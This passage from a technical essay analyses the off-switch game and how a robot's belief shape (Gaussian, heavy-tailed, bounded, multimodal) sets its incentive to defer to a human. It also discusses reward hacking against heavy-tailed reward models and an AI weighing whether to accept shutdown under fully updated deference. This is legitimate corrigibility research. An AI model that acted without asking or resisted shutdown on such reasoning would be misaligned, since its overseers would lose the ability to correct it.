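The kernel shows how much Robbie gains, per unit of probability, when Harriet's probability of approval rises at a given point on the scale. Under a Gaussian belief, a rise counts equally wherever it occurs, so only the average slope of her approval probability matters for the first term. Under a flat belief, Robbie gains little if Harriet can tell a hotel worth 58 from one worth 59, because so little of the range lies above those values. Under Student's t with k = 3, the kernel is half the variance at the mean and five times the variance at three standard deviations from it.

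Extreme values are also rare, so the total weight at each point is the kernel multiplied by the density. The slope of this product is −(u − μ)p(u), which is positive below the mean and negative above it. The weight therefore peaks at the mean for every belief, but how fast it falls depends on the belief. At three standard deviations, it is about a ninetieth of its peak for the Gaussian and a tenth for Student's t with k = 3. If a human gives haphazard answers about ordinary proposals but reliably stops catastrophes, her approval rises mostly far out in the lower tail, where a robot with a Gaussian belief would give her judgment very little weight.

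Harriet should still switch from no to yes at zero, not at the mean. If she approved only hotels worth more than 10, the first term would rise from 12 to 12.5, but she would overrule Robbie half the time, and the second term would rise from 4 to 5. Δ would fall to 7.5.

Some beliefs have no Stein kernel. *On existence and uniqueness of univariate Stein kernels* (Döbler, 2025) proves that a belief with a smooth density has one only if the density is positive across its whole range. One of the paper's examples of a belief without a kernel is an even mixture of a uniform belief from −2 to −1 and another from 1 to 2. Suppose the robot holds this belief about an action's value, and a rational human judges the action. Her approval changes at zero, in the gap where the robot puts no probability. Her approval curve is flat everywhere the robot considers possible, so its average slope over the belief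 is zero. Her answer is still worth 0.75 to the robot, because P and N are both half of 1.5.

Averaging the slope over a different distribution fixes this. Döbler uses one whose density at t is E[(U − μ) × 1{U ≥ t}]/σ², where 1{U ≥ t} is 1 if U is at least t and 0 otherwise. This density stays positive across the gap. If U* is a value drawn from this distribution, the first term of Theorem 2 becomes σ²E[π′(U*)], which works for every belief with a finite, positive variance. In the example, σ² is 7/3 and the new density at zero is 9/28, so their product is 0.75.

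### The price of overstated uncertainty

If a larger σ makes a robot with a Gaussian belief more willing to defer, a designer might program it to be very unsure. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this idea in a simulation where a designer programs a robot for a customer they have never met. The designer knows how the value of an action varies across customers, for instance from market research, and each customer can give the robot a noisy estimate of the action's value to her. Both the variation and the noise are Gaussian. Bayes' rule combines them into a posterior with a fixed variance, but the designer can widen the robot's belief by making it treat the estimates as noisier than they are.

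The game's average value to the customer was highest when the robot's variance equalled that of the true posterior. Raising σ beyond that point increased Δ but lowered this value. When the robot had more actions to choose from in the simulation, the same level of Δ came with a greater loss of value to the customer.

Deferring does no harm when there is one action and the human is rational, so it can't cause the loss by itself. The loss could come from the human's mistakes, since a robot that overstates its uncertainty will ask her questions it should have settled itself. The paper points to a second source, which is that a robot too unsure of her preferences can't pick the right action to propose.

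For example, suppose market research gives hotel A an average value of 10 and hotel B an average of 0, each with a standard deviation of 20, and the noise in Harriet's estimates also has a standard deviation of 20. She estimates A's value at 5 and B's at 40. Robbie should weigh the research and her estimates equally, which gives posterior means of 7.5 for A and 20 for B, each with a standard deviation of 14.1. He proposes B, with a Δ of 0.5.

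Now suppose the designer has set the noise to 60. Robbie gives Harriet's estimates only a tenth of the weight, estimates A at 9.5 and B at 4, and proposes A. His Δ is 3.7, so by that measure he is far more deferential. But under the correct posterior, asking about A is worth 10.2, and asking about B would have been worth 20.5. Harriet can refuse hotel A, but she can't tell Robbie with a yes or no that he should have proposed B. Each further hotel on the list gives him another chance to propose the wrong one.

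Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that designers should represent the robot's uncertainty accurately, because an overconfident robot is hard to correct and an underconfident one is ineffective. The deference result in *The Veto Variable* (2026) also requires calibrated uncertainty. In Benavoli and colleagues' model, the robot learns its belief from the human's choices. They ask whether designers could use their knowledge of human preferences to choose starting beliefs that favour deference. In the simulation, such a starting belief would help the customer only if it brought the robot's variance closer to that of the true posterior.

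## Heavy tails and bounded ranges

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues plotted Δ only for Gaussian beliefs, under which a robot has almost nothing to gain by asking once the belief's mean is three standard deviations from zero. If the belief has the same mean and standard deviation but heavier tails, the robot can gain nearly thirty times as much. When the mean is close to zero, though, heavier tails give the robot less reason to ask.

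### Four beliefs with the same variance

The table gives Δ/σ for four symmetric beliefs when the human is rational. Student's t has three degrees of freedom throughout. The last row shows how far the mean can be from zero before the robot stops asking, if each question lowers the payoff by 0.01σ.

| Distance of the mean from zero | Uniform | Gaussian | Laplace | Student's t |
|---|---|---|---|---|
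| 0 | 0.433 | 0.399 | 0.354 | 0.318 |
| 1σ | 0.077 | 0.083 | 0.086 | 0.068 |
| 2σ | 0 | 0.0085 | 0.021 | 0.023 |
| 3σ | 0 | 0.0004 | 0.005 | 0.011 |
| Asking stops at | 1.5σ | 1.9σ | 2.5σ | 3.2σ |

All these figures follow from Δ = min(P, N). With m = |μ|/σ, the ratio Δ/σ for the uniform belief is (√3 − m)²/(4√3) when m is below √3 and zero otherwise. For the Laplace belief it is exp(−√2 × m)/(2√2), and for Student's t it is (1 − m × arctan(1/m))/π. At m = 3, the Student's t formula gives (1 − 0.965)/π, or about 0.011.

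When the mean is zero, Δ is half the average distance of U from zero. Because σ is based on squared distances, rare extreme values account for much of it under Student's t, and most values lie closer to the mean than under a Gaussian with the same σ. The average distance is 0.64σ, compared with 0.80σ for the Gaussian. In a close call, little is usually at stake, so the robot gains less from the human's answer than it would under the Gaussian.

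The columns of the table must cross because, when a belief keeps its shape and only its mean varies, the area under the curve of Δ against the mean is σ²/2 for every shape with a finite variance. As the mean rises from 0 to x, the loss from a possible value at a distance x below the mean falls linearly from x to 0, and it stays at 0 beyond that. This makes a triangle of area x²/2. Values above the mean make the same triangles where the mean is negative, because there they count as gains. Averaging the triangles over the belief gives half the variance. For beliefs with the same variance, a curve that is lower near zero must therefore be higher elsewhere, and for heavy-tailed beliefs that is far from zero.

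Robbie's decision about the hotel is close, since his belief about its value has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 28.9. Asking gained him 8 under his flat belief, and would gain him 7.2 under a Gaussian, 6.3 under a Laplace and 5.3 under Student's t. If the mean were 87, about three standard deviations above zero, asking would gain him nothing under the flat belief, 0.01 under the Gaussian and 0.3 under Student's t.

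### How fast the incentive falls

For a robot inclined to act, Δ is the chance that the human says no multiplied by the average loss that her refusal prevents. At three standard deviations, these are:

| Belief | Chance of refusal | Average loss prevented by a refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 1 in 740 | 0.28σ |
| Laplace | 1 in 140 | 0.71σ |
| Student's t | 1 in 140 | 1.6σ |

A confident robot with a Gaussian belief expects that if it is wrong, it is only slightly wrong. The average loss a refusal prevents is roughly σ²/μ when the mean is large, so it shrinks as the robot grows more confident. Under a Laplace belief, the average loss stays the same however far the mean is above zero. Under a Student's t belief, it grows to about half of μ, so the robot expects its rare mistakes to be large. When the mean is three standard deviations above zero, the Laplace and Student's t robots expect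 refusals about equally often, and the Student's t robot has twice the incentive to defer only because the losses it expects to avoid are larger.

Because of these differences, Δ declines at three different rates as the mean moves away from zero. For a Gaussian, Δ is close to σφ(m)/m² when m is large. Moving the mean from 2σ to 3σ divides Δ by 22, and moving it from 3σ to 4σ divides Δ by 53. For a Laplace, every further standard deviation divides Δ by 4.1. For a power law, where the chance of a deviation larger than x falls in proportion to 1/xᵏ, Δ falls in proportion to 1/μᵏ⁻¹. Student's t with three degrees of freedom has k = 3, so doubling a large mean cuts Δ to about a quarter.

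Reducing the penalty for asking therefore helps some robots much more than others. If the penalty fell from 0.01σ to 0.0001σ, the Gaussian robot would stop asking when its mean was 3.4σ from zero instead of 1.9σ, and the Laplace robot at 5.8σ instead of 2.5σ. The robot with a Student's t belief would keep asking until its mean was 33σ from zero, where it expects a refusal about once in 160,000 proposals.

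Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) give a formal test for heavy tails in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. A distribution is heavy-tailed if, for every positive t, the probability of exceeding x, multiplied by exp(tx), grows without limit as x increases. Student's t-distribution passes this test, but the Laplace distribution fails because the product shrinks when t is small enough. The same test applied to −U shows whether the losses are heavy-tailed. They also mention the well-known result that when the sum of two independent heavy-tailed quantities is very large, the most likely reason is that one of them is extreme, not that both are fairly large. If Robbie adds up a hotel's value from its features and has a heavy-tailed belief about each, he should expect a very bad hotel to have a single dreadful fault.

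At three standard deviations, with a cost of 0.01σ, whether the robot asks depends on whether its belief is a Laplace or a Student's t distribution. Its data may not settle which to use. *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) points out that, under thick tails, Bayesian methods need a reliable prior, which nobody can readily observe, and that the speed of learning depends heavily on the distribution. Two observers with the same evidence may not agree in any useful time. Two equally careful designers could therefore build robots that differ in whether they ask in this case.

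Product testing is one field where researchers have enough data to estimate the tails. A firm testing a product idea has a choice like Robbie's, because the idea may have positive or negative value and the firm can drop it for zero. *A/B Testing* (Azevedo, Deng and colleagues, 2018) analysed about 1,500 experiments on Microsoft's search engine Bing, each of which compared a proposed change with the existing version. The true values of the ideas fitted a Student's t distribution with between one and two degrees of freedom. That distribution is a natural starting belief about the value of a new, untested idea.

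With so few degrees of freedom the variance is infinite, so Δ/σ has no meaning, but Δ itself is finite as long as the mean is. For two degrees of freedom and a scale of s, the formula is

Δ = (√(μ² + 2s²) − |μ|)/2.

This is 0.71s at a mean of zero and 0.05s at a mean of 10s, and from there it falls only in proportion to 1/μ.

Radner and Stiglitz showed in 1984 that, under certain conditions, a very small amount of evidence is worth almost nothing because it hardly ever changes the decision. Azevedo and colleagues found that, in their model, this conclusion reverses when the tails are so heavy that the third moment, an average of cubed values, is infinite. A few rare ideas then account for most of the value, and a small test is enough to spot them. The researchers advise Bing to run more and smaller experiments. By the same reasoning, a quick look from Harriet could provide most of the value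 of a careful study if Robbie's uncertainty is mainly about rare and very large effects.

### Which tail counts

A robot whose belief has a positive mean gains N by asking, and N depends only on the losses. Heavy tails helped the confident robots in the table because their beliefs are symmetric, so the losses have a heavy tail as well as the gains.

A belief can be lopsided, with no value more than one standard deviation above the mean and an exponential tail of losses below it. Reorganising someone's files is like this, since it may save a few hours at best and destroy years of work at worst. If the mean is positive, Δ is σ × exp(−(1 + m)). When the mean is three standard deviations above zero, Δ is 0.018σ, compared with 0.011σ under Student's t. A robot with the lopsided belief therefore has a stronger reason to ask than one with the Student's t belief, even though an exponential tail is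 formally light.

If the belief is reversed, so that the gains have the long tail and no value is more than one standard deviation below the mean, the variance stays the same. But once the mean is above σ, every possible value is positive and Δ is zero. At a mean of zero, Δ is 0.368σ for both the original belief and its mirror image.

The effect on behaviour is just as lopsided. When asking reduces the reward by 0.01σ, the robot with the long loss tail asks whenever its mean is between 0.86σ below zero and 3.6σ above it. It stops asking sooner when the mean is negative because the action is unlikely to turn out much better than it expects. A robot with the long tail on the gain side instead asks between 3.6σ below zero and 0.86σ above, so it checks far more of the plans it doubts than of the plans it favours. If a designer wants a robot to ask before it does something harmful, the shape of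 the loss tail matters, but a single measure of how heavy-tailed a belief is may reflect the gain tail instead.

### Beliefs with no mean

Some distributions have tails so heavy that their mean doesn't exist. One is the Cauchy distribution, which is Student's t with one degree of freedom and has a density of 1/(π(1 + v²)) at the value v. Wilkinson explains in *The unexpected value of the future* that a mean is the expected gain minus the expected loss. For the Cauchy distribution both are infinite, so the mean is undefined even though the distribution is symmetric about zero.

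The Pasadena game has the same defect and is easier to follow by hand. Nover and Hájek introduced it in *Vexing expectations* in 2004. A player tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. If that takes n tosses, the player wins 2ⁿ/n when n is odd and loses 2ⁿ/n when n is even. The player gets 2 with probability 1/2, −2 with probability 1/4, 8/3 with probability 1/8, and so on. Multiplying each payoff by its probability gives the series 1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + …, which adds up to about 0.69. However, adding the same terms in a different order can give any total, including plus or minus infinity, and nothing about the game makes one order the right one.

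Suppose Robbie has a belief of this shape about a plan. Acting has no expected value, so he can't say whether it is better or worse than switching off. Deferring to a rational Harriet has infinite expected value, 1 + 1/3 + 1/5 + ..., but he can't compare that with acting, so Δ is undefined.

We can still compare the options without using probabilities, because deferring to a rational human yields at least as much as acting or switching off for every value of U. If the coin first lands heads on the second toss, acting yields −2 and deferring yields 0. If it first lands heads on the third, both yield 8/3. Colyvan argued in *No expectations* (2006) that this kind of dominance reasoning can give the correct answer where expected value fails, and that decision theory should therefore use more than one rule.

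In 2008 Colyvan turned the idea into a method, relative expectation theory, which takes the difference between two options' payoffs in each state of the world and averages those differences. Meacham illustrates it in *Difference Minimizing Theory* with the Altadena game, which pays one unit more than the Pasadena game for every number of tosses. Neither game has an expected value, but the difference between them is always 1, so the average difference is 1 and the Altadena game is better.

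The same method works for the off-switch game. Deferring beats acting only when U is negative, by an average of N, and beats switching off only when U is positive, by an average of P. In the Pasadena case both averages are infinite, so deferring is better than either alternative, and Robbie doesn't need to know whether acting is better than switching off. If only the gains have an infinite average, deferring beats acting by N, which is finite.

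An agent that counts the whole future may find it hard to avoid beliefs with no mean. Wilkinson models distant civilisation as clusters too far apart to affect one another, each of which may found new clusters or die out. If founding is at least as likely as dying out, the expected total of years lived is infinite. Those years might be good or bad on average, so the expected gain and the expected loss are both infinite, and the mean is undefined. Even if the agent doubts the model, its belief has no mean as long as it gives such a gamble any positive probability. Wilkinson concedes that someone might reasonably give a literal Pasadena game zero probability, but considers it far more overconfident to give zero probability to humanity's surviving into the distant future. Endless growth may be impossible, but Wilkinson thinks we plausibly don't know that, which could be enough to make some positive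 probability reasonable.

If asking a question lowers the payoff by c, deferring no longer dominates acting, but the average difference between deferring and acting is N − c, which is still infinite. A robot that followed relative expectation theory would therefore ask however large c was, even if it gave the Pasadena-like plan a probability of one in a billion. Such a robot would be useless because it would always defer.

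### Objections to comparing state by state

The standard axioms of decision theory don't require a robot to respect dominance in these cases. Terrence Fine proved that they allow any finite values for the Pasadena and Altadena games, so an agent can satisfy them and still prefer the Pasadena game, whose payoff is always one unit lower. Nover and Hájek report the result in *Complex Expectations* (2008). They consider this consequence absurd and think the standard theory needs new axioms. Without such axioms, a designer who wants a robot to defer under such a belief has to add the dominance rule separately.

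Averaging the differences in each state also works only if the choice doesn't affect which state occurs. Meacham describes a friend who tosses a coin that favours you if you accept a big bet, and a fair coin if you accept a small one. The big bet is clearly better, but the probabilities of heads and tails depend on the choice, so relative expectation theory doesn't apply. The off-switch game avoids this problem by fixing U before the robot moves. If Harriet's view of a plan depended on whether Robbie had asked her, Robbie would face the same problem as the bettor.

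The two options' outcomes must also be matched state by state. If the Altadena and Pasadena games use separate coins, a good result in one can coincide with a bad result in the other, and the positive and negative differences between their payoffs both have infinite averages. The theory then can't rank the games, although playing the Altadena game is surely still better. Something similar could happen to Robbie if asking Harriet took a day and the plan's value were redrawn overnight. Her answer would concern tomorrow's value, which he couldn't match with today's.

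Meacham's repair sorts each option's outcomes from worst to best and compares those at the same rank, median with median and worst tenth with worst tenth. The separate coins then make no difference, and the Altadena game is better by 1 again. Under this rule, Robbie should defer even if the value is redrawn, because the two options match in the upper ranks, and in the lower ranks deferring has zeros where acting has losses. The rule assumes that two gambles with the same probabilities of the same payoffs are equally good. Several philosophers reject that principle because, with some other plausible assumptions, it leads to a contradiction in cases like these. Meacham calls the principle close to common sense and argues against giving it up.

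Neither version of the theory can rank the Pasadena game against doing nothing. Meacham thinks this is a mild defect, since the right answer isn't obvious. Wilkinson thinks it disqualifies the theory, because any choice that changes the probability of humanity's survival has this form. In the off-switch game, the gap matters only when the robot can't ask the human, because it would then have to choose between acting and switching off without the theory's help.

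Colyvan's 2006 paper also argued that whether to play the Pasadena game is an ill-posed question. Hájek and Nover reply in *Perplexing expectations* (2006) that the question is a good one. This dispute, too, is about playing versus not playing, and a robot that can defer to a rational human doesn't need to resolve it.

A more serious problem arises when the human knows more than the robot but doesn't know everything. Russell and Isaacs (2020), in *Infinite Prospects*, describe Lin, who values money in proportion to its amount and owns a ticket for the St Petersburg game. The game pays 2ⁿ dollars if a coin first lands heads on toss n, so the ticket is worth more to her than any finite sum. Someone offers to swap it for $100 plus a ticket to an identical game with a different coin. Lin spends $50 travelling to make the swap, and when she arrives she learns that the other ticket has won $16.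 She prefers to keep her own ticket and goes home $50 poorer. She would have done the same whatever the other ticket had won, because every possible prize is finite. By her own standards, she would have done better to commit to the swap and never look at the result. In a variant, she pays to avoid learning the result.

The example also works with two plans, A and B, in place of the tickets, where B comes with a bonus of 100. Robbie has a St Petersburg belief about each plan and prefers B because of the bonus. Harriet shares his beliefs and values, but she has also found out exactly what B is worth. Whatever that value is, she will choose A. Asking her would therefore amount to choosing A, so Robbie goes ahead with B instead of deferring to her, even though she wants the same things and knows more about the plans.

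If Harriet knew the value of both plans, she would choose the better one, so deferring would again be at least as good as either plan in every case. The dominance argument therefore needs a human who knows everything that bears on the choice. If Robbie's beliefs had finite means, it would be enough for Harriet to be better informed than Robbie, because Good's theorem would guarantee that her advice was worth having on average, but that guarantee does not hold for St Petersburg beliefs.

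Russell and Isaacs conclude that preferences like Lin's are defective. They defend the Countable Sure Thing Principle, under which an agent that would prefer one option after every possible answer to a question must prefer it before hearing the answer. An agent that obeys this principle can't have real-valued utilities with no upper limit. Russell and Isaacs find the usual arguments for bounded utility, such as the appeal to intuition, unconvincing. People have a poor feel for large numbers, and participants in one experiment offered no more to save 20,000 birds than to save 2,000. Bounded utilities do avoid Lin's problem, but Russell and Isaacs think some unbounded kinds of value would too.

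Another option is to keep U unbounded and make the robot less sensitive to extreme values. Wilkinson considers replacing each value with a utility that grows more slowly, for instance the square root of its absolute value, with the original sign kept. Under a Cauchy belief centred on zero, P and N then become finite, at 0.71 each, and Δ exists again. The robot would still agree with the human about the sign of every outcome, but if she judges gambles by their average value, it would no longer weigh them as she does.

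### Bounds and clipping

A bound on U guarantees a finite mean and so a well-defined Δ. It also limits how large Δ can be. Suppose the worst possible loss is L and the best possible gain is G. For a given mean, Δ is largest when the belief puts all its probability on those two extremes, which gives

Δ ≤ L(G − μ)/(L + G).

With Robbie's range of −40 to 60 and mean of 10, the limit is 40 × 50/100 = 20. For a reward between −1 and 1 with a mean of 0.9, the limit is 0.05. If asking lowered the payoff by more than 0.05, the robot would not ask under any belief with this mean and range.

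If the range of possible values is wholly above zero, the robot has no reason to ask, even if it is unsure whether the action is worth 1 or 1,000. This is a strong conclusion to draw from an assumption about which values are possible. Wilkinson discusses regularity, the principle that only impossible things deserve zero probability. A robot that followed it would rule out losses only if they were impossible. But the principle is controversial, and a tiny probability of a small loss would add almost nothing to Δ anyway.

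The location of a bound can matter more than whether there is one. If a Cauchy belief centred on zero is clipped, so that every value beyond a limit counts as the limit, Δ is 1.8 when the limit is ±100 and 4.7 when it is ±1,000,000. Kwa and colleagues point out that a distribution over a finite set of inputs is always bounded, so it can't be heavy-tailed in the technical sense. They treat it as heavy-tailed in effect if it reaches large enough values and a heavy-tailed curve fits it well up to that point. A robot whose belief has very distant bounds will behave much like one whose belief has none.

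Designers have a good reason to choose tighter bounds. Kwa and colleagues study language models trained to maximise a learned reward while staying close to an earlier version of the model. They prove that if the errors in the reward are heavy-tailed, some policies can earn arbitrarily high reward while being no more useful than the earlier model. A bounded or light-tailed reward prevents this. The reward models they tested seemed to be light-tailed, but Kwa and colleagues expect future ones may not be.

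But clipping rewards can weaken a robot's reason to ask. Suppose an action is worth +1 with probability 0.99 and −50 with probability 0.01. The mean is 0.49 and the expected loss is 0.01 × 50 = 0.5, so Δ is 0.5. Clipping the rewards at ±5 changes the −50 to −5, which lowers the expected loss, and therefore Δ, to 0.05 and raises the mean to 0.94. If asking reduces the reward by 0.1, the robot asks under the original rewards but acts without asking under the clipped ones. Under the original rewards, the expected value is 0.89 for asking and 0.49 for acting.

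When disaster is more likely, clipping can make a harmful action look worthwhile to the robot. At a probability of 5%, the action is worth 0.95 − 2.5 = −1.55, so a robot that couldn't ask would switch itself off. After clipping, the action seems to be worth 0.95 − 0.25 = 0.70, and Δ is 0.25. If asking reduces the reward by 0.3, which is more than Δ, the robot acts without asking, even though asking would have been worth 0.65.

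If asking is free and the human is rational, the clipped robot still prefers to ask, because clipping doesn't change the sign of any value. If the human sometimes rejects good plans by mistake, the robot may prefer to act even when asking is free.

Clipping only the gains would avoid most of this. The problem that worries Kwa and colleagues comes from extremely high scores, so capping gains would deal with it without changing N. The lower mean would also make a robot that is inclined to act slightly less so. But the cap would lower Δ for plans the robot is inclined to drop, where Δ equals P. If a plan is worth −1 with probability 0.99 and +50 with probability 0.01, capping gains at 5 cuts Δ from 0.5 to 0.05. If asking Harriet reduces the reward by 0.1, the robot would then switch itself off without mentioning the plan, and one time in a hundred she would miss a plan worth +50.

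## Beliefs with several separate peaks

If Robbie thinks Harriet is either travelling for work or saving for a house, his belief about how much she would value the expensive hotel is multimodal, with one peak for each possibility.

### One peak for each theory

Robbie can build his belief in two steps. For each theory of what Harriet wants, he works out what he would believe about U if that theory were true. He then adds these beliefs together, each multiplied by the probability of its theory. Statisticians call the result a mixture. P and N are averages, so they combine in the same way:

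P = w₁P₁ + w₂P₂ + … and N = w₁N₁ + w₂N₂ + …

Here w₁ is the probability of the first theory, and P₁ and N₁ are the expected gain and loss if that theory is true. With a rational human, Δ is still the smaller of P and N.

Suppose Robbie assigns a 60% probability to the work theory, under which his belief is a Gaussian with a mean of 30 and a standard deviation of 15. He assigns the other 40% to the saving theory, under which the mean is −20 and the standard deviation is 10. The overall mean is 10, as in the original example. P is 18.1 and N is 8.1, so Δ is 8.1, almost the same as under the flat belief.

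Nearly all of that comes from finding out which theory is true. If Robbie already knew, asking would gain him only 0.13 under the work theory and 0.08 under the saving theory. For any mixture, Δ splits exactly into two parts:

Δ = [w₁max(μ₁, 0) + w₂max(μ₂, 0) + … − max(μ, 0)] + [w₁Δ₁ + w₂Δ₂ + …]

The first bracket is the value of learning which theory is true, here 18 − 10 = 8. The second is the average incentive that would remain once the robot had learned this, here 0.11. The first bracket is zero if the means under all the theories are on the same side of zero. For example, a robot whose belief has two narrow peaks at 5 and 50 has no reason to ask, even though the peaks are far apart.

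The sums make sense only if the values under every theory are on the same scale. Doubling all the numbers in a utility function doesn't change the preferences it describes, so a person's preferences under each theory don't determine how to compare values between theories. Doubling the values under the saving theory would raise Robbie's Δ from 8.1 to 16.1. For hotels, money can provide a common scale, since he can ask how much she would pay under each theory.

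Without such a yardstick, a designer could give every theory the same range. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, avoid the problem by scoring the probability that a person attains each possible goal, which always lies between 0 and 1. They point out that a goal with enormous utilities then can't dominate the others. But equal ranges also hide differences in stakes. For example, a theory under which the hotel ruins Harriet would count no more than one under which it mildly annoys her.

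### Replacing the peaks with a single bell curve

A robot that can't store or calculate with a complicated belief may replace it with a Gaussian. For example, it might believe that an action is worth about +1 with 95% probability and about −10 with 5%, where each peak has a standard deviation of 0.2. The expected gain is 0.95 and the expected loss is 0.05 × 10 = 0.5, so Δ is 0.5. The table compares this belief with two Gaussian substitutes.

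| Belief | Mean | Standard deviation | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two peaks | 0.45 | 2.4 | 0.50 |
| Gaussian with the same mean and variance | 0.45 | 2.4 | 0.75 |
| Gaussian fitted to the main peak | 1 | 0.2 | 0.00000001 |

The first substitute overstates the incentive by half. It also misdescribes the danger. A robot using it expects the human to refuse 43% of the time and to prevent an average loss of 1.8 when she does, but she would actually refuse 5% of the time and prevent a loss of 10. If asking lowered the payoff by 0.6, this robot would ask when it shouldn't and lose an average of 0.1 each time. With even chances of +10 and −10, the Gaussian understates the incentive, giving a Δ of 4 when the true value is 5.

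The second substitute, which keeps only the main peak, removes the robot's reason to ask. If asking lowers the payoff by 0.1, a robot with the full belief asks and expects a payoff of 0.85. The one-peak robot acts without asking. It expects 1 but gets 0.45 on average, because it loses 10 one time in twenty. If the chance of the bad outcome were 10%, acting would be worth −0.1 on average, so a robot that couldn't ask should switch itself off, but the one-peak robot would still act.

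Standard fitting methods can produce this error. Variational inference, a common method, approximates a complicated belief with the simple distribution closest to it, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The usual version of this measure heavily penalises a Gaussian for covering values that the true belief makes nearly impossible, such as those between the peaks, but hardly penalises it for missing a small peak. Here the Gaussian on the main peak scores ln(1/0.95), or about 0.05, where 0 is a perfect match. It would get the same score if the second peak were at −10,000. Anyone testing such an approximation on preference data would therefore have to check its effect on N as well as its fit.

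A point prediction is a single number with no uncertainty attached, so it discards even the width of the remaining peak. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, prove that when the human is only partly rational, a robot stays under her supervision only if it explicitly models its uncertainty about her utility. They conclude that designers must give up the point predictions that ordinary neural networks produce. The two-peak example shows that a model of uncertainty can meet this condition and still be useless if it keeps only the width of the main peak.

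### A veto and a free choice

So far Robbie has had one action to propose. With several, the shape of his belief about each one no longer settles whether he asks. Suppose Harriet has one of two goals, which he considers equally likely, and he can choose among three actions:

| Action | Value under goal 1 | Value under goal 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | −10 |
| B | −10 | 10 |
| C, a compromise | c | c |

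Taken alone, A has a Δ of 5, the largest possible for a standard deviation of 10. If he proposes A and Harriet can only allow it or switch him off, he expects 0.5 × 10 = 5. If she could choose freely between A and B, he would expect 10, because she would always pick the one that suits her goal.

When c is greater than 5, C is better than proposing A under a veto. Harriet would approve C under either goal, so Robbie gains nothing by asking about it, and even a small penalty for asking makes him act without her. If c is 6, she gets 6, when a free choice would have given her 10. Robbie's decision is still correct, given that she can only approve or veto what he proposes. If she could choose between A and B, he would consult her until c reached 10 minus the penalty for asking.

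Robbie has the most reason to choose the compromise, C, when he is least sure of her goal. If he gives goal 1 a probability of p, letting her veto the more promising of A and B has an expected value of 10 times the larger of p and 1 − p. C must therefore be worth more than 9.5 for Robbie to choose it over asking her when p is 95%, but only more than 5 when p is 50%.

The advantage of a free choice depends on how the values of the actions vary together. In every row below, A and B are each equally likely to be worth 10 or −10, so Robbie's belief about either action alone doesn't change. The free choice includes the option to switch him off.

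| Relation between the values of A and B | Veto over A | Free choice |
|---|---|---|
| Always opposite | 5 | 10 |
| Independent | 5 | 7.5 |
| Always the same | 5 | 5 |

Wängberg and colleagues simplified the original game by keeping only the sign of U and its average on each side of zero. That works for one action but not for this table, because Harriet's best choice here depends on both values at once.

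A robot that could continue after a refusal would also avoid the problem. Robbie could propose A and, if Harriet said no, propose B. He would learn from her refusal that she has goal 2, so the two proposals together would be worth 10, though he would have to ask an extra question half the time. In the off-switch game, he can't do this because a refusal switches him off. Most real assistants can make a second suggestion, so the difference between a veto and a free choice matters most when a person can only say no by stopping the machine.

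Philosophers have long discussed compromises of this kind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* presents a 1991 example by Frank Jackson, in which a doctor, Jill, treats a patient with a minor skin complaint. One drug will bring partial relief, worth +90. Of the other two, one is a complete cure, worth +100, and one is fatal, worth −100, but Jill can't tell which is which. Each of these has an expected value of 0, so she should prescribe the first drug, although it is certainly not the best one. If a pharmacist knew which drug was fatal but could only veto Jill's choice, prescribing one of the risky drugs would have an expected value of 50, still less than 90. A pharmacist who could name the cure would raise the value from 90 to 100.

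Jill would be making a mistake if she chose the drug most likely to be best. She would never prescribe the safe drug under this rule, which is called My Favourite Option in a text published by the Happier Lives Institute. A robot that keeps only the main peak makes a similar mistake. If Robbie thought goal 1 was 51% likely and ignored goal 2, he would choose A and expect a value of 10, although A's average value across both goals is 0.2. He would neither choose the compromise nor ask the human.

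A robot could also value Harriet's options in themselves. Heitzig and Potham propose an objective under which an AI favours situations where people can attain many different goals, without guessing which goals they have. By their measure, someone who can reliably choose among k outcomes has log₂k bits of power. If each outcome counts as one possible goal, Harriet has 0 bits when the robot takes C and 1 bit when it lets her choose freely between A and B. This robot would therefore let her choose even where Robbie would take C. But a veto over A also gives her 1 bit, since she can have either A or shutdown, so the measure does not reflect that the free choice is worth twice as much to her.

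The measure also accounts for mistakes. In the setting that Heitzig and Potham consider natural, it squares the probability of attaining each goal. A choice between A and B then beats a guaranteed C only if Harriet has more than a 71% chance of picking the option she wants.

People can also reveal their goals by what they do. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) studies a person and a robot who take turns placing blocks to build one of two Tetris shapes. Only the person knows which shape she wants. At the key step, the first shape requires a block at the side, while the second allows a block either at the side or on top. If the robot assumes she picks at random among the moves that suit her goal, it will consider a side block twice as likely if she wants the first shape as if she wants the second. Her move can therefore at most double the odds that she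 wants the first shape.

If the robot begins with more than two thirds of its probability on the second shape, doubling the odds of the other shape isn't enough to change which one it builds. At 70%, for example, seeing the side block lowers that figure only to 54%. The robot builds the wrong shape whatever she does, and assuming that she is more rational doesn't help. It has a peak at the right shape and isn't especially confident at the start, but her available moves don't carry enough information to shift most of the probability to that peak.

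Lazarski and Fernández Fisac change how the robot interprets the move. A person who wanted the second shape, and knew that the robot was watching, would put the block on top, because that move fits only the second shape. The robot can infer from a side block that she wants the first one. In the class of games they study, one exchange then settles the goal whatever the robot believed beforehand, so she has something close to a free choice. Other researchers have worried that the robot then relies too much on people choosing their moves to inform it. It could misread her if she wanted the second shape but put a block at the side without thinking. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that the robot responds more to her actions, and so gives her more control, even when its model of her is inaccurate.

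### Three candidate utility functions

Compromise also affects whether an advanced AI would accept being shut down. In Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference*, Eliezer Yudkowsky imagines an AI that considers three utility functions equally likely to be correct. No single outcome comes close to the best attainable under all three. The AI also believes that the humans' own efforts tend to score fairly well on whichever function is correct.

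The AI starts to pursue the first function and sees its programmers walking towards the shutdown button. It infers that the first function is wrong, and now gives the other two 50% each. It could carry on regardless, switch to the second or the third, pursue the average of the two, or shut down and leave the humans to pursue what they value. Write x for the best outcome it can reach by pursuing the average, and h₂ and h₃ for what the humans would achieve without it if the second or the third function were right. The AI prefers shutdown to pursuing the average when

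0.5 × U₂(x) + 0.5 × U₃(x) < 0.5 × U₂(h₂) + 0.5 × U₃(h₃).

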